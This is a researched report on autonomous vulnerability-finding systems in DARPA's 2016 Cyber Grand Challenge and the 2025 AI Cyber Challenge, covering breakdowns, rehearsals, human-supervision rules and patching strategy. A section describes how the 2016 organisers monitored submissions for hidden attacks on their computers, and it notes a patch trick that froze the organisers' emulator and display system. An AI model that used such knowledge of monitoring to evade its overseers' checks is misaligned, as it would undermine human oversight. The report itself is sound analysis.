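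Team Atlanta describes another bug that might have lost it the competition. Atlantis was meant to repair the projects and leave the test programs alone, so a line of code made it skip any file with "fuzz" in its path. A few hours before the deadline, during a last test, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" into the project names. Atlantis would have treated every file as a test program and produced no patches. Based on the final's figures, it would have kept fewer than 100 of its 392.8 points and finished sixth. The team fixed the line and later learned that none of the projects in the final had such a name.

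BugBuster earned more points for proofs than any system except Atlantis, but only 14.2 points for patches. According to the team's own analysis, cited by Zhang and colleagues, it lost most of the points it should have had because of a bug in submission. lkmidas, writing about 12 hours before the results and so without knowing about the bug, describes late changes that may have led to it. The organisers settled the rules on duplicate patches late, and the team then added two components very close to the deadline, which lkmidas calls "a nightmare for testing". One component tested patches against the flaws that other patches were meant to fix, and the other chose which patches to submit.

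By a rough calculation, the software bug dropped BugBuster at least two places, to sixth, although the team had made stability its guiding principle. Buttercup earned 1.93 points for patches for every point it earned for proofs. At that rate, BugBuster would have earned 135 points for patches and passed Buttercup to take second place, even without any extra bundles. At Artiphishell's much lower rate, it would have come fourth. The lower rate may be fairer, since lkmidas thought that BugBuster's patching agent had weaker tools than its rivals'.

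Artiphishell came from Shellphish, the team that had entered Mechanical Phish in 2016. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, which compared the designs before the results were known, singles out a component named Grammar Guy. It used language models to write rules for valid inputs, such as what a web address or a database query must look like, then improved the rules by checking which parts of the code the inputs had failed to reach. Grammar Guy was supposed to use a large part of the team's $50,000 language-model budget, but the team spent only $2,900 of it. Shellphish's post-mortem lists several faults, including an incorrect setting for that budget. A limit set too low would explain the low spending, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether it was too low or too high.

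FuzzingBrain is the only system for which they report no breakdown, even though its team wrote more than 90% of the code with AI tools. Its structure may have protected it. The 23 strategies were separate scripts that depended on very little else, so a fault in one had few ways to spread. FuzzingBrain did lose 13.5 points for inaccurate submissions, most of which came in bursts on a few tasks.

### Small obstacles that hid flaws

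A system could also keep running but miss a flaw its tools could find. Zhang and colleagues examined planted vulnerabilities that systems in the final had missed even though ordinary fuzzing could detect them, and attributed most of these misses to practical obstacles.

Some projects replaced the tools that the systems expected to use. Several teams had installed modified versions of Jazzer, the standard fuzzer for Java, but PDFBox downloaded its own copy of Jazzer when it was built, so the teams' improvements had no effect. The image library libavif started its fuzzer in an unusual way, with similar results.

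One flaw in the system-management software systemd caused a crash only when the same process handled an input a second time, because the first run left behind a pointer to memory that the program had already released. The organisers ran each submitted input 100 times, so they would have seen the crash. Some systems checked their inputs only once, so they missed the crash and discarded valid proofs.

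Buttercup was the only system that correctly handled a flaw in the video decoder dav1d. Fuzzers usually work with sanitizers, which are checks added to a program so that it stops as soon as a certain kind of error occurs. The most common sanitizer detects misuse of memory, but the dav1d flaw was an arithmetic overflow, in which a number grew too large for the space reserved for it. Only a different sanitizer would report that.

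Some systems also miscounted flaws when sorting crashes. The proxy program shadowsocks had five planted flaws that were in the same function and differed only in their line numbers. Systems that grouped crashes by function counted them as one. Finer sorting would have separated them, but in other cases it would have mistaken more crashes from a single flaw for separate flaws. That could lead to duplicate patches, which lowered a team's accuracy.

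Atlantis missed a patch because of a similar compromise. Its designers limited each repair to 30 minutes because dozens of tasks might be waiting. An agent has to rebuild the project to test each attempt, and building Wireshark takes nearly eight minutes even on a 128-core machine. In a later laboratory test, one of Atlantis's agents repaired a Wireshark flaw that it had no time to repair in the final.

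Each of these obstacles is easy to understand in hindsight, and an engineer who had seen the project could have dealt with it quickly. The designers, however, had to prepare for projects they hadn't seen. They could predict that some project would break an assumption, but they had no list of their assumptions to check.

Triggering two flaws in curl required an input that had been encrypted or similarly transformed, and the language models kept getting the calculations wrong. In PDFBox, one shallow flaw made the program hang so often that fuzzers could not reach deeper ones. A system could have patched the shallow flaw and continued searching, but no team had built one that did this.

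### Would basic tools have done as well?

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the more advanced techniques had added by running plain parallel fuzzing on the same challenges. This method runs many copies of a standard fuzzer that share useful inputs, with no language models. It found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities under laboratory conditions. They conclude that a system applying basic techniques reliably would have ranked in the top three.

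In finding flaws, Buttercup earned an average of 1.87 points for each of its 28 proofs. At that rate, 34 proofs would have scored about 64 points, putting it third behind Atlantis and BugBuster. A slower fuzzer would have scored less, and to beat RoboDuck's 54.3 points it would have needed to submit its proofs, on average, within the first 40% of the time allowed.

The final ranking also depended on patches. If the basic system had patched as quickly as Buttercup and bundled each patch with a proof, it would have needed 17 successful patches to pass RoboDuck's total of 210.7. That seems possible, because two simple patching agents each repaired about half of the 63 flaws in another laboratory test. But the fuzzer and the agents didn't necessarily succeed on the same flaws, and an agent can't use a proof that the fuzzer never found. The claim is plausible for the final ranking, but the fuzzing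 result doesn't establish it.

Working "reliably" was also much harder in the final than in the laboratory, where nobody had to prepare one system for dozens of unknown tasks at once and then leave it alone for six days. A basic fuzzer in the final would have faced the same oversized Wireshark build and replacement tools. BugBuster is a better test of the claim, because it searched mainly by conventional fuzzing and stayed active throughout. It came second on proofs, which supports the claim, at least for finding flaws. But it was more than a basic system, with custom fuzzers, a collection of inputs from old bugs, and a language model that wrote new inputs.

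The choice of challenges favoured fuzzing as well. In some projects, including shadowsocks, the organisers made most of the flaws easy to find by fuzzing because they wanted to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. They released these challenges in phases 3 to 7, so the systems that broke down early missed many of the easiest points. The missed points also lowered the score needed to finish in the top three, since two of the three prize-winners stopped scoring well before the end.

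In *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), curl's lead developer describes the flaws planted in curl as "rather straight forward" and not deeply hidden. The developer adds that the other projects may have been harder, and suspects that the real difficulty was picking out the planted flaws from the many other problems that such tools report. Another AI tool had recently listed more than 600 possible issues in curl. But a flaw that an expert can easily recognise may still be hard to trigger. Neither the fuzzers nor any of the seven systems could reach two of the six flaws planted in curl, which had encrypted or transformed inputs.

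The seven systems found 22 planted flaws that plain fuzzing missed, eight in C and 14 in Java, which suggests that the language models helped. In 15 of these cases the system had received a proposed change to the code, and a model could read the change and work out what input would reach it. Other flaws needed a correctly structured spreadsheet or PDF file, or text that would turn into a forbidden file path only after decoding, and random variation almost never produces such inputs. FuzzingBrain's results also support the models' usefulness, because it used only parallel fuzzing and language models, with no special fuzzing techniques, and still found several flaws that plain fuzzing had missed.

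If DARPA's count of 54 flaws found is right, the seven systems together found 32 of the 34 flaws that the basic fuzzing tools could detect. Individual systems, however, missed many of them.

### Who wrote the 2026 study

Most of what is publicly known about these failures comes from a study that Zhang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security, an academic conference, in August 2026. Many of them had a stake in the competition. The conference lists 21 authors. Eight were at Georgia Tech, the home of Team Atlanta. Three were at Texas A&M University, which led the FuzzingBrain team, and two were at SIFT, the company behind Lacrosse. Six worked for Kudu Dynamics, the contractor that helped DARPA run the event.

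The main conclusion, that stability explains most of the gap in the scores, favors the winner, Team Atlanta, which had already named robustness as its first priority when it explained its victory. The benefit to the other two teams is less clear, and Kudu Dynamics had an interest in showing that the competition had measured something useful. But the study also reports facts that are awkward for its own authors, including the silent failure on poi, Lacrosse's crash and FuzzingBrain's inaccurate patches. At least two authors checked each technical analysis, and the teams reviewed the passages about their systems before submission.

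The explanations for Buttercup's and RoboDuck's failures are the least certain. Zhang and colleagues had to infer the causes from incomplete records, and none of them lists an affiliation with Trail of Bits or Theori, which developed the two systems. The explanations for Lacrosse, BugBuster and Artiphishell draw on post-mortems or analyses by their own teams.

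## Could rehearsal or human supervision have caught the failures?

A full-length rehearsal would probably have exposed the fault that stopped Mayhem. The 2025 teams had three long rehearsals, which uncovered many faults of the same kind but could not test code that a team wrote after the last one. Someone able to restart the system might have rescued Mayhem in 2016 and Lacrosse in 2025. Fixing most of the other failures would have required someone to free disk space, change a setting or correct the code, and a few gave no sign that anything was wrong.

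### Practice sessions in 2016

Before the 2016 final, the teams could practise in two ways, neither much like a full game. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes both from Team Shellphish's side. DARPA didn't hand out the server that would run the game, because teams could have searched it for weaknesses to attack. It instead supplied the Virtual Competition, which could start a game but could not judge exploits, test patches, generate network traffic or calculate scores. The teams had to write those parts themselves from a specification, and couldn't be sure their versions behaved like the real ones.

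DARPA also let the teams connect to the real server in "sparring partner" sessions. Eight groups (the seven teams and the organisers' infrastructure staff) shared one server, and DARPA wiped it between sessions so that no group could learn anything about another. Sessions began without warning and lasted about 30 minutes on average. A team missed its turn if its machine wasn't running and checking for the server when the session began, which happened to Shellphish "depressingly frequently".

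One session began during a database migration, when the central database of Shellphish's machine was offline. The team started the machine's components by hand and coordinated them using sheets of paper in place of the database. This let them test the individual components, but not whether the machine could run without people.

Half an hour of rehearsal allowed five rounds, compared with 96 in the final. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues thought five rounds could show that a machine's basic functions worked, but not that it was reliable. The teams also had to use those rounds to work out how DARPA measured the performance of patched programs.

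A fault that builds up slowly is very hard to notice in a five-round practice session. The machine in the earlier example, which needs 5% longer than a round to process each round's data, would end the session a quarter of a round behind. That is less than a minute and a half, and the team could easily overlook it. To fall a full round behind in practice, a machine would have to need 20% more time than it had, but over the 96 rounds of the final, a shortfall of just over 1% would be enough.

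The load was probably also lighter during practice runs, since each team had the server to itself and no rivals were attacking. The bug that made Mechanical Phish download all the recorded traffic every minute caused larger downloads as traffic increased. Even a long run against the Virtual Competition wouldn't have revealed it unless the team had generated realistic traffic of its own.

Shellphish prepared for sudden failures. DARPA had given each team 64 servers. In Shellphish's tests, programs regularly ran out of memory and whole servers stopped responding. The team divided most of its system, Mechanical Phish, into small components that stored no data of their own, so that management software could restart any component on another server. It also kept several copies of the database. In tests, Mechanical Phish kept attacking and patching with up to two thirds of its servers down. But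 none of this helped with the traffic bug, which overloaded one part of the system while the servers were still working.

A ten-hour run against a home-made server, with heavy artificial traffic, might have exposed the faults in both Mayhem and Mechanical Phish. Shellphish had little time for such a run because they built most of Mechanical Phish in about three months. ForAllSecure had worked on Mayhem for two years, but one of its engineers said they had never done a run as long as the final.

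### Exhibition rounds in 2025

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planned for rehearsal from the start of the final stage. According to Zhang and colleagues, they tested their own infrastructure in several internal rounds between January and March 2025. They then held three unscored exhibition rounds for the teams, increasing the number of challenges each time. As in the final, the teams had no access to their systems during a round.

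Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), a post from April, gives the plan for the first two rehearsal rounds. The first opened on 1 April with two challenges and allowed 48 hours for each. The second was due on 6 May and was to have 15 to 30 challenges, with up to four running at once. Systems would get eight hours for a challenge based on a proposed code change and 24 hours for one that covered a whole project. In each round, a team could spend $20,000 on computing and $10,000 on language models. The final allowed each team $135,000 in all and had 53 challenges, so even the second rehearsal was to have, at most, little more than half as many.

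lkmidas lists the faults that the rounds exposed in BugBuster. In the first round, one group of fuzzers stopped halfway through because their collection of saved inputs had become so large that the system spent too long compressing and unpacking it. The component that checked and sorted crashes couldn't keep up with the fuzzers. Both faults resemble the likely cause of Mayhem's failure, since work was arriving faster than the system could process it. BugBuster's team, however, discovered them nearly three months before the final.

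To fix the problem with saved inputs, the team added a component that discarded the redundant ones. That component was too slow in the second round, so the team devised a faster method. BugBuster also began to hit the usage limits on its language models, and the software that carried messages between components crashed under the load. The team considered replacing the messaging software but instead made each component better at handling that software's errors. The organisers were right to make each rehearsal larger, because a fix that worked with two challenges could fail with fifteen.

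Team Atlanta also had problems with language models during the exhibition rounds, including exhausted quotas and unexplained outages, and built Atlantis to handle them. Zhang and colleagues believe that repairs made after these rounds prevented failures in the final. Prevented failures can't be counted, but lkmidas's list makes their claim easy to believe.

Yet six of the seven systems still had notable faults in the final. Some of the systems' code was newer than the last rehearsal. After the third exhibition round, late rulings by the organisers led BugBuster's team to add the two patch components that may have caused its submission bug. Those components first ran at full scale in the final. Smaller changes by the organisers, such as a new way of building the projects, also tended to break something that took a day or two to repair. The risk would have been smaller if the organisers had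 finalised the rules before the last rehearsal and the teams had then stopped changing their code, but the teams would have lost several weeks of improvements.

Other faults may have appeared only under conditions that the rehearsals lacked. If Wireshark did fill the disks of Buttercup and RoboDuck, a rehearsal would have needed a project of similar size to expose the weakness. Lacrosse's central scheduler might have had enough memory for every shorter round and still run out in the final.

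The rehearsals also failed to expose the most dangerous fault in Atlantis, the winning system. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, recalls that the team found a very serious fault six hours before the deadline, after it had submitted Atlantis, and was fixing it at five in the morning. Kim says the fault came down to a single line, so it was almost certainly the check for "fuzz" in file paths, which could have stopped Atlantis from producing any patches.

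The check had survived because "fuzz" in a path had reliably indicated a test program in the earlier challenges and in Team Atlanta's own benchmark. The team ran that benchmark every day, but it couldn't reveal the mistake because it was built on the same assumption as the code. The last test exposed the mistake because the organisers supplied the project names. BugBuster's team had also made its own test collection, starting with more than 200 known bugs from over 80 projects. Such a collection can show whether a system handles the kinds of project its designers expect, but it is less useful for finding cases they have overlooked.

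### The restart that DARPA refused

During the 2016 final, a robotic arm carried discs of game data off the isolated stage to the organisers, who passed some of the data to the teams. Mayhem's builders could see the traffic records in this data and the machine's temperature and power readings, but not its scores, its internal records or the backlog they later suspected.

They asked DARPA to let them reboot the machine, which they expected to reconnect to the game by itself. DARPA refused after its audit. In Vamosi's account, Mike Walker explained that the organisers would allow a recovery only if the hardware or the contest's own software had caused the failure. Walker said the contest required full autonomy, and "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail".

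Refusing to allow a manual restart was reasonable for a contest. DARPA wanted to know how machines would do without human help, and a well-timed restart depends on someone recognising that the machine is in trouble. Allowing one would also have been unfair to teams such as Shellphish, who had spent a lot of time making their machine recover from failures by itself.

However, DARPA had let people monitor, start and restart the machines at the 2015 qualifier, as long as they didn't use anything they learned from the challenge binaries. This shows that people can keep a machine running without helping it find flaws. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say the rule made it less important to build a "bulletproof" system. The qualifier lasted 24 hours, much longer than the final, but it was a poor test of reliability because people could step in after a crash. There were also no opponents to send traffic,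 so Mayhem could not have built up the kind of backlog it probably had in the final.

Whether a restart would have worked depends on the cause. If the backlog was in the machine's working memory, a restart would have cleared it. If it was in the database, Mayhem might have resumed its late work. A failing disk would have stayed slow. If a restart had cleared the backlog and a new one had grown at the same rate, Mayhem could have played for nearly 50 more rounds, about as many as remained in the game.

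A small separate program, rather than a person, could have watched for three silent rounds, a clear sign of trouble, and rebooted the machine. It would have had to check for results, because a check that only tested whether Mayhem was running would have found nothing wrong. The "heartbeat" signals from Atlantis had the same weakness on the two poi tasks nine years later.

The 2025 final also strictly prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits, but a person with access to the systems would have had days to notice most of the breakdowns.

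### What the 2016 organisers monitored

The 2016 organisers closely supervised the software that the machines submitted. *CGC Monitor*, a conference talk by Thompson and Vidas about the system used to do this, explains that the finalists included some of the world's best hackers, who were used to subverting such contests. Nearly $7 million of government money was at stake, and a team could have hidden an attack on the organisers' computers in its machine and left the machine to submit it.

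The monitor consisted of many simulated copies of the game's computers, running on 32 servers. It ran the machines' exploits, patched programs and traffic filters in these copies and observed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Machines were supposed to take control of the challenge binaries but not of the kernel beneath them, so the monitor looked for changes to the tables that the kernel uses to manage memory, and for changes of user identity that might give a program an administrator's powers. It also looked for code that had no reason to run at that moment, and for "return" instructions that didn't follow a function call, which are a sign of attacks that string together fragments of existing code. All the checks ran outside the simulated computers, where a submission would have had difficulty interfering with them.

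Thompson and Vidas found no attempt to subvert the organisers' computers. The finalists had built their machines to look for flaws in the challenge binaries, so a person would almost certainly have had to plan such an attack beforehand.

Mechanical Phish did disrupt the organisers' equipment in another way. It added an instruction to some of its patched programs that could freeze QEMU, a common tool for running one computer's software on another. Its designers, Shellphish, wrote this trick to prevent rivals from analysing the programs, and knew what it did to QEMU. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that, as a side effect, the trick also froze the organisers' display system while that system was showing an attempted attack.

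The monitor couldn't help with Mayhem's failure. It inspected submissions, and Mayhem's had stopped arriving in time to count.

### Explaining the results afterwards

Thompson and Vidas also used their simulator to find out which flaws the machines had exploited. An exploit can work even if no one, including its maker, knows exactly what is wrong with the program. The patches helped little because most of them added general protections. Thompson and Vidas therefore adapted the simulator to let an analyst pause at a successful exploit and run the program backwards to find where a corrupted value had come from. The simulator saved frequent snapshots as the program ran, so it could go back by returning to an earlier snapshot and running forward to the point the analyst wanted.

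The machines produced working exploits for 20 of the 82 challenges. In six of these, they used a flaw that the challenge's author hadn't known about, and in four they used the intended flaw in an unexpected way. But when several machines exploited the same challenge, they all found the same flaw and used it in essentially the same way, so one machine's exploit would have been a good guide to another's.

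Researchers could analyse the game in such detail because the organisers had made it repeatable. For example, the organisers generated the random numbers from a starting value to which DARPA and all the teams had contributed. Nobody could predict the numbers during the game, but researchers could reproduce them later.

The finalists' own machines are much harder to study. Mayhem's team kept few logs, which made sense for a machine that would play only one final. The 2025 teams had more reason to keep logs because they expected to run their systems again. BugBuster's team, for instance, used its logs to diagnose the semifinal breakdown.

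The records of the 2025 final are better than those of Mayhem's failure, but still incomplete and out of order. Zhang and colleagues could tell from them that RoboDuck was still working on old tasks and that Atlantis was idle on poi, but could seldom trace a result to a single technique.

When a fuzzer finds an input that crashes a project, it may have started from an input that a language model wrote, and the model may have examined that part of the code because another tool had marked it as suspicious. In five of the seven systems, the language models passed even their failed attempts to the fuzzers. To divide the credit among the techniques, an analyst would have to trace the input through every step. Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests of basic tools are an indirect way around this problem. Rerunning each system with one technique switched off would give a more direct answer, but Team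 Atlanta spent about $103,000 on a single run.

### Which failures could a person have fixed?

The table lists what a supervisor with access to each system's records might have noticed during the finals. Nobody was allowed to try the remedies, so they are inferred from the suspected causes.

| System | Possible warning sign | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | No traffic for three rounds | Restart, perhaps after deleting the backlog |
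| Lacrosse | Hundreds of proofs for one flaw, then little activity | Restart the scheduler |
| Buttercup, RoboDuck | Few new results and, probably, a full disk | Delete old files or add disk space |
| Artiphishell | Very low spending on language models | Correct the budget setting |
| BugBuster | Many proofs but few accepted patches | Correct the code |
| Atlantis | No results on either poi task | Unknown |
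| Mechanical Phish | No analysis of recent traffic | Correct the code |

A restart alone would probably have helped only Mayhem and Lacrosse. Lacrosse might have run out of memory again, but a supervisor who checked it once a day could have restarted it several times. If full disks stopped Buttercup and RoboDuck, a restart would have left the files in place, though an engineer could have deleted them in minutes. Fixing BugBuster would have taken longer and been risky, because the engineer would have been changing code during the final.

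Even an attentive supervisor would have had trouble noticing Mechanical Phish's fault. Its traffic analysis was stuck, but it kept attacking and patching, so from outside it seemed to be working normally. Its team discovered the fault only after the game.

A supervisor would have found it even harder to notice the flaws that systems missed because of small obstacles. When PDFBox replaced a team's improved fuzzer with the standard one, fuzzing continued normally. When a system tested a valid proof once and discarded it, the record would have looked like any other false alarm. The supervisor would have seen a system that was running and finding flaws, but wouldn't have known how many to expect and so couldn't have told that it was finding too few.

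People can help find flaws that a machine misses if they work on the programs directly. After the 2016 final, Shellphish entered the DEF CON contest for human teams, with Mechanical Phish playing alongside them. As team members explored a program, the machine used the inputs they typed as starting points for its own search, and reached flaws it could not have found alone. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, Mechanical Phish produced more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities in this way.

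## Why did patching cost the 2016 machines points?

A patch took a program out of service for a round, and the new version often ran more slowly or lost some of its functions. The patch protected the program against attacks, most of which never happened. Mechanical Phish patched nearly everything and lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone, more than twice the gap between its score and second place.

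### Changing a program without its source code

A programmer can fix the greeter program by adding a line to its source code and running the compiler, which turns the source into machine instructions. The 2016 machines had only these instructions, not the source. Each instruction sits at a fixed address, and instructions refer to one another by address. Inserting one moves all the later ones, so existing jumps land in the wrong place.

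Team Shellphish describe two ways around this problem. One, the detour, leaves the original code where it is and overwrites a small piece of it with a jump to new code elsewhere in the file. The new code does what the overwritten piece did, makes the extra check and jumps back. Detours seldom break a program, but the jumping slows it down, and some pieces of code are too short to hold the jump.

Reassembly turns the whole program back into a list of instructions, adds the new ones and rebuilds it with fresh addresses. The result runs faster, but the tool has to work out which numbers in the file are addresses and which are ordinary data, and a mistake can break the program. Mechanical Phish made a detoured version of each program, a reassembled one, and a reassembled one with extra optimisation. It preferred the last, which was the fastest and the most likely to be broken.

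Its patches added general hardening. One protection scrambled the address that a function returns to, combining it with a random number when the function started and reversing the operation when it finished. In the greeter, an overlong name would still overwrite the address, but the reversal would turn the attacker's value into a meaningless one, so the program would crash instead of going where the attacker chose.

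This protection adds a few instructions to every function call. To limit the slowdown, Shellphish left out functions that looked safe, including any with more than five callers, which were probably common utilities. The protection could also break a working program. If the tool missed one of a function's exits, the program would leave through it without unscrambling the address and jump to the wrong place, even on harmless input. Shellphish therefore skipped functions whose exits the tool had trouble finding.

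A targeted fix, such as adding the greeter's missing length check, adds almost no overhead, but it only protects against a flaw the machine has already found. Shellphish planned targeted fixes but never finished them, partly because it had too few people and partly because it feared having to replace the same program several times.

The organisers wanted targeted fixes. Price and colleagues explain that the organisers penalised extra memory and running time partly to discourage hardening. Some challenge binaries were so small that a single extra page of memory could have reduced availability to zero. To give teams some room, the organisers padded every binary with a PDF document and code that read it. The teams found they could remove the padding and use the savings for hardening. Many patched programs used less memory or time than the originals.

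Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that carelessly removing the padding would have broken some programs, which used data from the PDF for other purposes. The researchers suspected that DARPA had put the data there to test the tools.

### When does a patch pay for itself?

Even a patch that stops every attack and has no side effects loses 200 points during its round of downtime if rivals would have left the program alone, or 100 if one would have exploited it. In each later round, the patch saves 100 points only if a rival would otherwise have broken in.

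Let p be the chance that a rival exploits the unpatched program in any one round, and n the number of rounds left after the downtime. The expected saving is 100 × p × n, and the expected cost is 200 − 100 × p. The patch therefore pays when

p > 2 / (n + 1).

With 15 rounds left, the chance has to exceed 2/16, or one in eight. With five rounds left, it has to exceed one in three. Programs stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average, so a machine rarely had many more than 15 left. The bonus for exploiting opponents doesn't change these thresholds, because it multiplies the points saved and the points lost by the same factor.

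Even a small side effect considerably raises the chance of exploitation needed to justify a patch. If the patch reduces availability to 0.95, the program earns 190 points instead of 200 in a round without exploits. With 15 rounds left, the chance of exploitation then has to exceed about 22% before patching raises the expected score.

But if a rival is certain to exploit the program every round, the machine loses only 100 points to downtime, and the patch produces a net gain from its second working round onward. Because rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 challenges, Price and colleagues conclude that machines should have waited for a successful attack before patching.

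Successful attacks were difficult to recognise, however. Machines could detect when their programs crashed, but a crash didn't always mean that an exploit had worked. They could also replay the recorded traffic, but the programs' behaviour was so complicated that replays were hard to interpret.

Price and colleagues describe an unnamed machine that generally patched only after signs of a break-in. At the last minute, its designers had removed the code for dealing with bad patches, and the machine left patched programs in place even when their availability was zero. A program with zero availability earned nothing, while one that rivals exploited in every round still earned 100 points per round.

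### Patching everything

Before the final, Team Shellphish considered four rules: never patch, patch when exploited, patch after attacking, or always patch. They chose to always patch because they expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the challenges. Teams had crashed roughly that share of programs in the 2015 qualifier, and Mechanical Phish could exploit the same share of DARPA's practice programs.

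Only 24% of the challenges were exploited. Patching everything would have made sense if the forecast had been right, but the qualifier had required only crashes, and exploits are harder to build. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs during the final but produced only 15 exploits, partly because of its own bugs.

Even the 24% figure can't be compared directly with one in eight, because rivals often needed several rounds to build an exploit and didn't hit every machine in every round. Mayhem patched only ten programs, so its record is a better guide to the danger. Rivals exploited Mayhem in 160 of 1,422 cases, or 11%, counting each program in each round as one case. The figure for Jima, the machine that rivals exploited most, was 13%. Both figures are close to one in eight, so perfect patches for every program would have roughly broken even.

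Mechanical Phish submitted a patch in a program's second round unless it had an exploit ready. If it did, it waited one more round so that the exploit could run first. If the patched program's availability later fell below a set threshold, the machine restored the original and never patched that program again. Restoring the original caused another round of downtime.

In round 2, when its patches for the ten opening programs would have taken those programs offline, Mechanical Phish scored 850 points. An idle machine would have earned 2,600. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*, a set of archived pages on the final, shows that Mechanical Phish replaced four more programs in a round soon afterwards.

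By the end of the final, Mechanical Phish had produced patches for 78 of the 82 challenges. It withdrew ten because they broke the program and seven because of poor performance, 22% of the total. Fewer than 2% of patches had failed in tests on the qualifier's programs, so the team had stopped testing patches thoroughly. During the final, a patched program only had to survive a few fixed inputs, such as the letter "B" or some blank lines.

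A timing bug added to Mechanical Phish's losses. The component that chose patches sometimes treated a round as still in progress after it had ended, so it submitted a different patch for the same program and caused a second round of downtime. Mechanical Phish made 107 submissions, second only to the 108 from Galactica, which finished fifth.

The patches did provide some protection. Rivals broke into Mechanical Phish's programs in 68 cases, 92 fewer than for Mayhem. At 100 points each, that difference is worth about 9,200 points, a little over half of the points lost to downtime. Xandra did slightly better, with 61 cases. Team Shellphish suspect that Xandra patched only when it detected an attack and that its patches were more effective.

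They also calculated how Mechanical Phish would have scored under two of the rules they had rejected.

| Rule | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Always patch (what happened) | 254,452 | 3 |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2 |
| Patch only after attacking | 271,506 | 1 |

The never-patch figure uses the same harsh assumption as the estimate for an idle team, that once an exploit had worked on anyone, it would work against Mechanical Phish in every later round. Even under that assumption, never patching would have gained the machine 12,613 points and $250,000 in prize money.

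Patching after attacking works well because it limits downtime to programs with a known flaw. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 challenges, and no program could earn more than 400 points in a round, so downtime for the first patch to each would have taken away at most 6,000 points, compared with 17,000. Those programs also needed protection most, because opponents could copy an exploit from the recorded traffic or find the same flaw themselves.

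Mechanical Phish's first place in the table is uncertain because the simulation leaves the other teams' scores unchanged, even though most of Mechanical Phish's programs would have been unpatched and easier to attack. Its simulated lead over Mayhem is 1,464 points. Mayhem could earn up to 33 points for each extra opponent it exploited, so 44 more successful attacks on Mechanical Phish could have erased that lead. Second place under the never-patch rule is more certain because the margin is about 5,000 points.

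### Performance that teams could not measure

Slow patches kept one of the best bug-finders in the 2015 qualifier out of the final. Trail of Bits, which later built Buttercup, reports in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that it found verified bugs in 65 of the 131 programs, the second-highest number of any team, and patched 94. It still finished ninth, and only seven teams could qualify.

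Its system translated each program into LLVM bitcode, a form that compilers use internally, added checks there and translated the result back into machine instructions. The company had built both general and targeted patches, and it chose the general ones because they also covered bugs the system had missed. They checked every use of memory that the system couldn't prove safe. Of the 94 patched programs, 56 kept all their functions, 30 kept some, and eight didn't work at all.

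Slowdowns did more damage. DARPA kept its measuring tools secret, so Trail of Bits wrote its own. With these tools, the patches appeared to use too much memory but little extra processor time. The engineers therefore reduced memory use at the expense of speed, which the official results showed was the wrong choice.

| Median overhead | Processor time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own measurement, worst patching method | 33% | 69% |
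| Official measurement | 76% | 28% |

Under the qualifier's rules, a program lost no points for the first 10% of overhead and scored nothing at 100%. Trail of Bits would have scored 106 points and come second according to its own measurements, but its official score was 21.36.

Trail of Bits could have found the error beforehand at DARPA's two practice events, held with the official tools in December 2014 and April 2015, but its patching system wasn't fully working until after the second. Shellphish crashed only 42 programs and protected 49, but its faster patches helped it qualify.

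The 2016 finalists faced the same difficulty with a smaller allowance. Team Shellphish's performance measurements differed from DARPA's by about 10% for the same programs, twice the 5% overhead that the rules allowed without penalty. DARPA's readings also changed from round to round even when the program hadn't. The team gave up measuring performance during the final and relied on DARPA's readings, which arrived only after a patch was running.

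The official practice readings were also wrong for a time. According to the Cyber Grand Challenge's *Event FAQ*, the trial system capped the performance values it reported when it should have set a lower limit. The organisers corrected the error after the sessions on 25 March 2016, a little over four months before the final.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues argue that a secret penalty formula makes sense when people can adjust their tactics during a game, but the 2016 designers could not.

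Network filters were even harder to judge, because teams could not measure before the game how much a filter would slow down requests. The organisers measured the total time each request took as well as processor time, because they expected teams to move much of their defensive work into the filters. During the final, it turned out that filters for one program could slow down others. Changing a filter also put its program out of service for a round.

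Only two teams used filters, which appear in the archived records for Rubeus and Xandra. Price and colleagues found that the filters were very simple and cut off connections containing data that looked like a reference to the protected page of memory.

### Why did Rubeus and Mechanical Phish suddenly lose points?

Both machines had a few rounds in which they scored far less than an idle machine would have.

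| Machine | Round | Points | Idle machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubeus | 26 | 1,687 | 2,700 |
| Rubeus | 27 | 744 | 2,800 |
| Rubeus | 28 | 1,002 | 2,800 |
| Rubeus | 29 | 1,353 | 2,800 |
| Rubeus | 30 | 2,281 | 2,900 |
| Mechanical Phish | 40 | 1,048 | 2,900 |
| Mechanical Phish | 41 | 1,160 | 2,900 |
| Mechanical Phish | 42 | 1,600 | 2,900 |

Team Shellphish trace the drop of their machine, Mechanical Phish, to a single patch for a program code-named NRFIN_00066. After Mechanical Phish patched that program in round 39, all its other patched programs slowed drastically in the next two rounds, so the machine withdrew every patch.

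The archived records fit this account. Lunge Technology lists only two replacements by Mechanical Phish in round 40 and one in round 41. Downtime from those three replacements could explain at most 600 of the 3,592 points that Mechanical Phish lost compared with an idle machine, so most of the loss must have come from slow or broken programs. In round 42, Lunge Technology lists seven replacements at once, including NRFIN_00066. The eight programs still running earned 200 points each, which accounts for the whole score of 1,600.

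Shellphish list the episode among DARPA's difficulties with scoring, but the organisers give a different explanation. Each machine's programs all ran on one server, and Price and colleagues found that at least two teams had slowed their own servers with faulty patches. They describe one machine that withdrew good patches because an unrelated program was using too much processor time. They don't name the machine, but their description closely matches Mechanical Phish.

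The rule for withdrawing patches treated each program's reading as evidence about that program's own patch. Because the programs shared a server, one bad patch could make every patch look bad. In round 42, withdrawing only the newest patch would probably have reduced the loss from 1,300 points to 200. The designers could have foreseen this problem from the shared server, but testing one program at a time would not have revealed it.

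This episode may also explain why so many patches seemed to perform badly. Over the whole game, Mechanical Phish withdrew seven patches for poor performance, and in round 42 it replaced seven programs. If these were the same seven, perhaps only one of them was slow.

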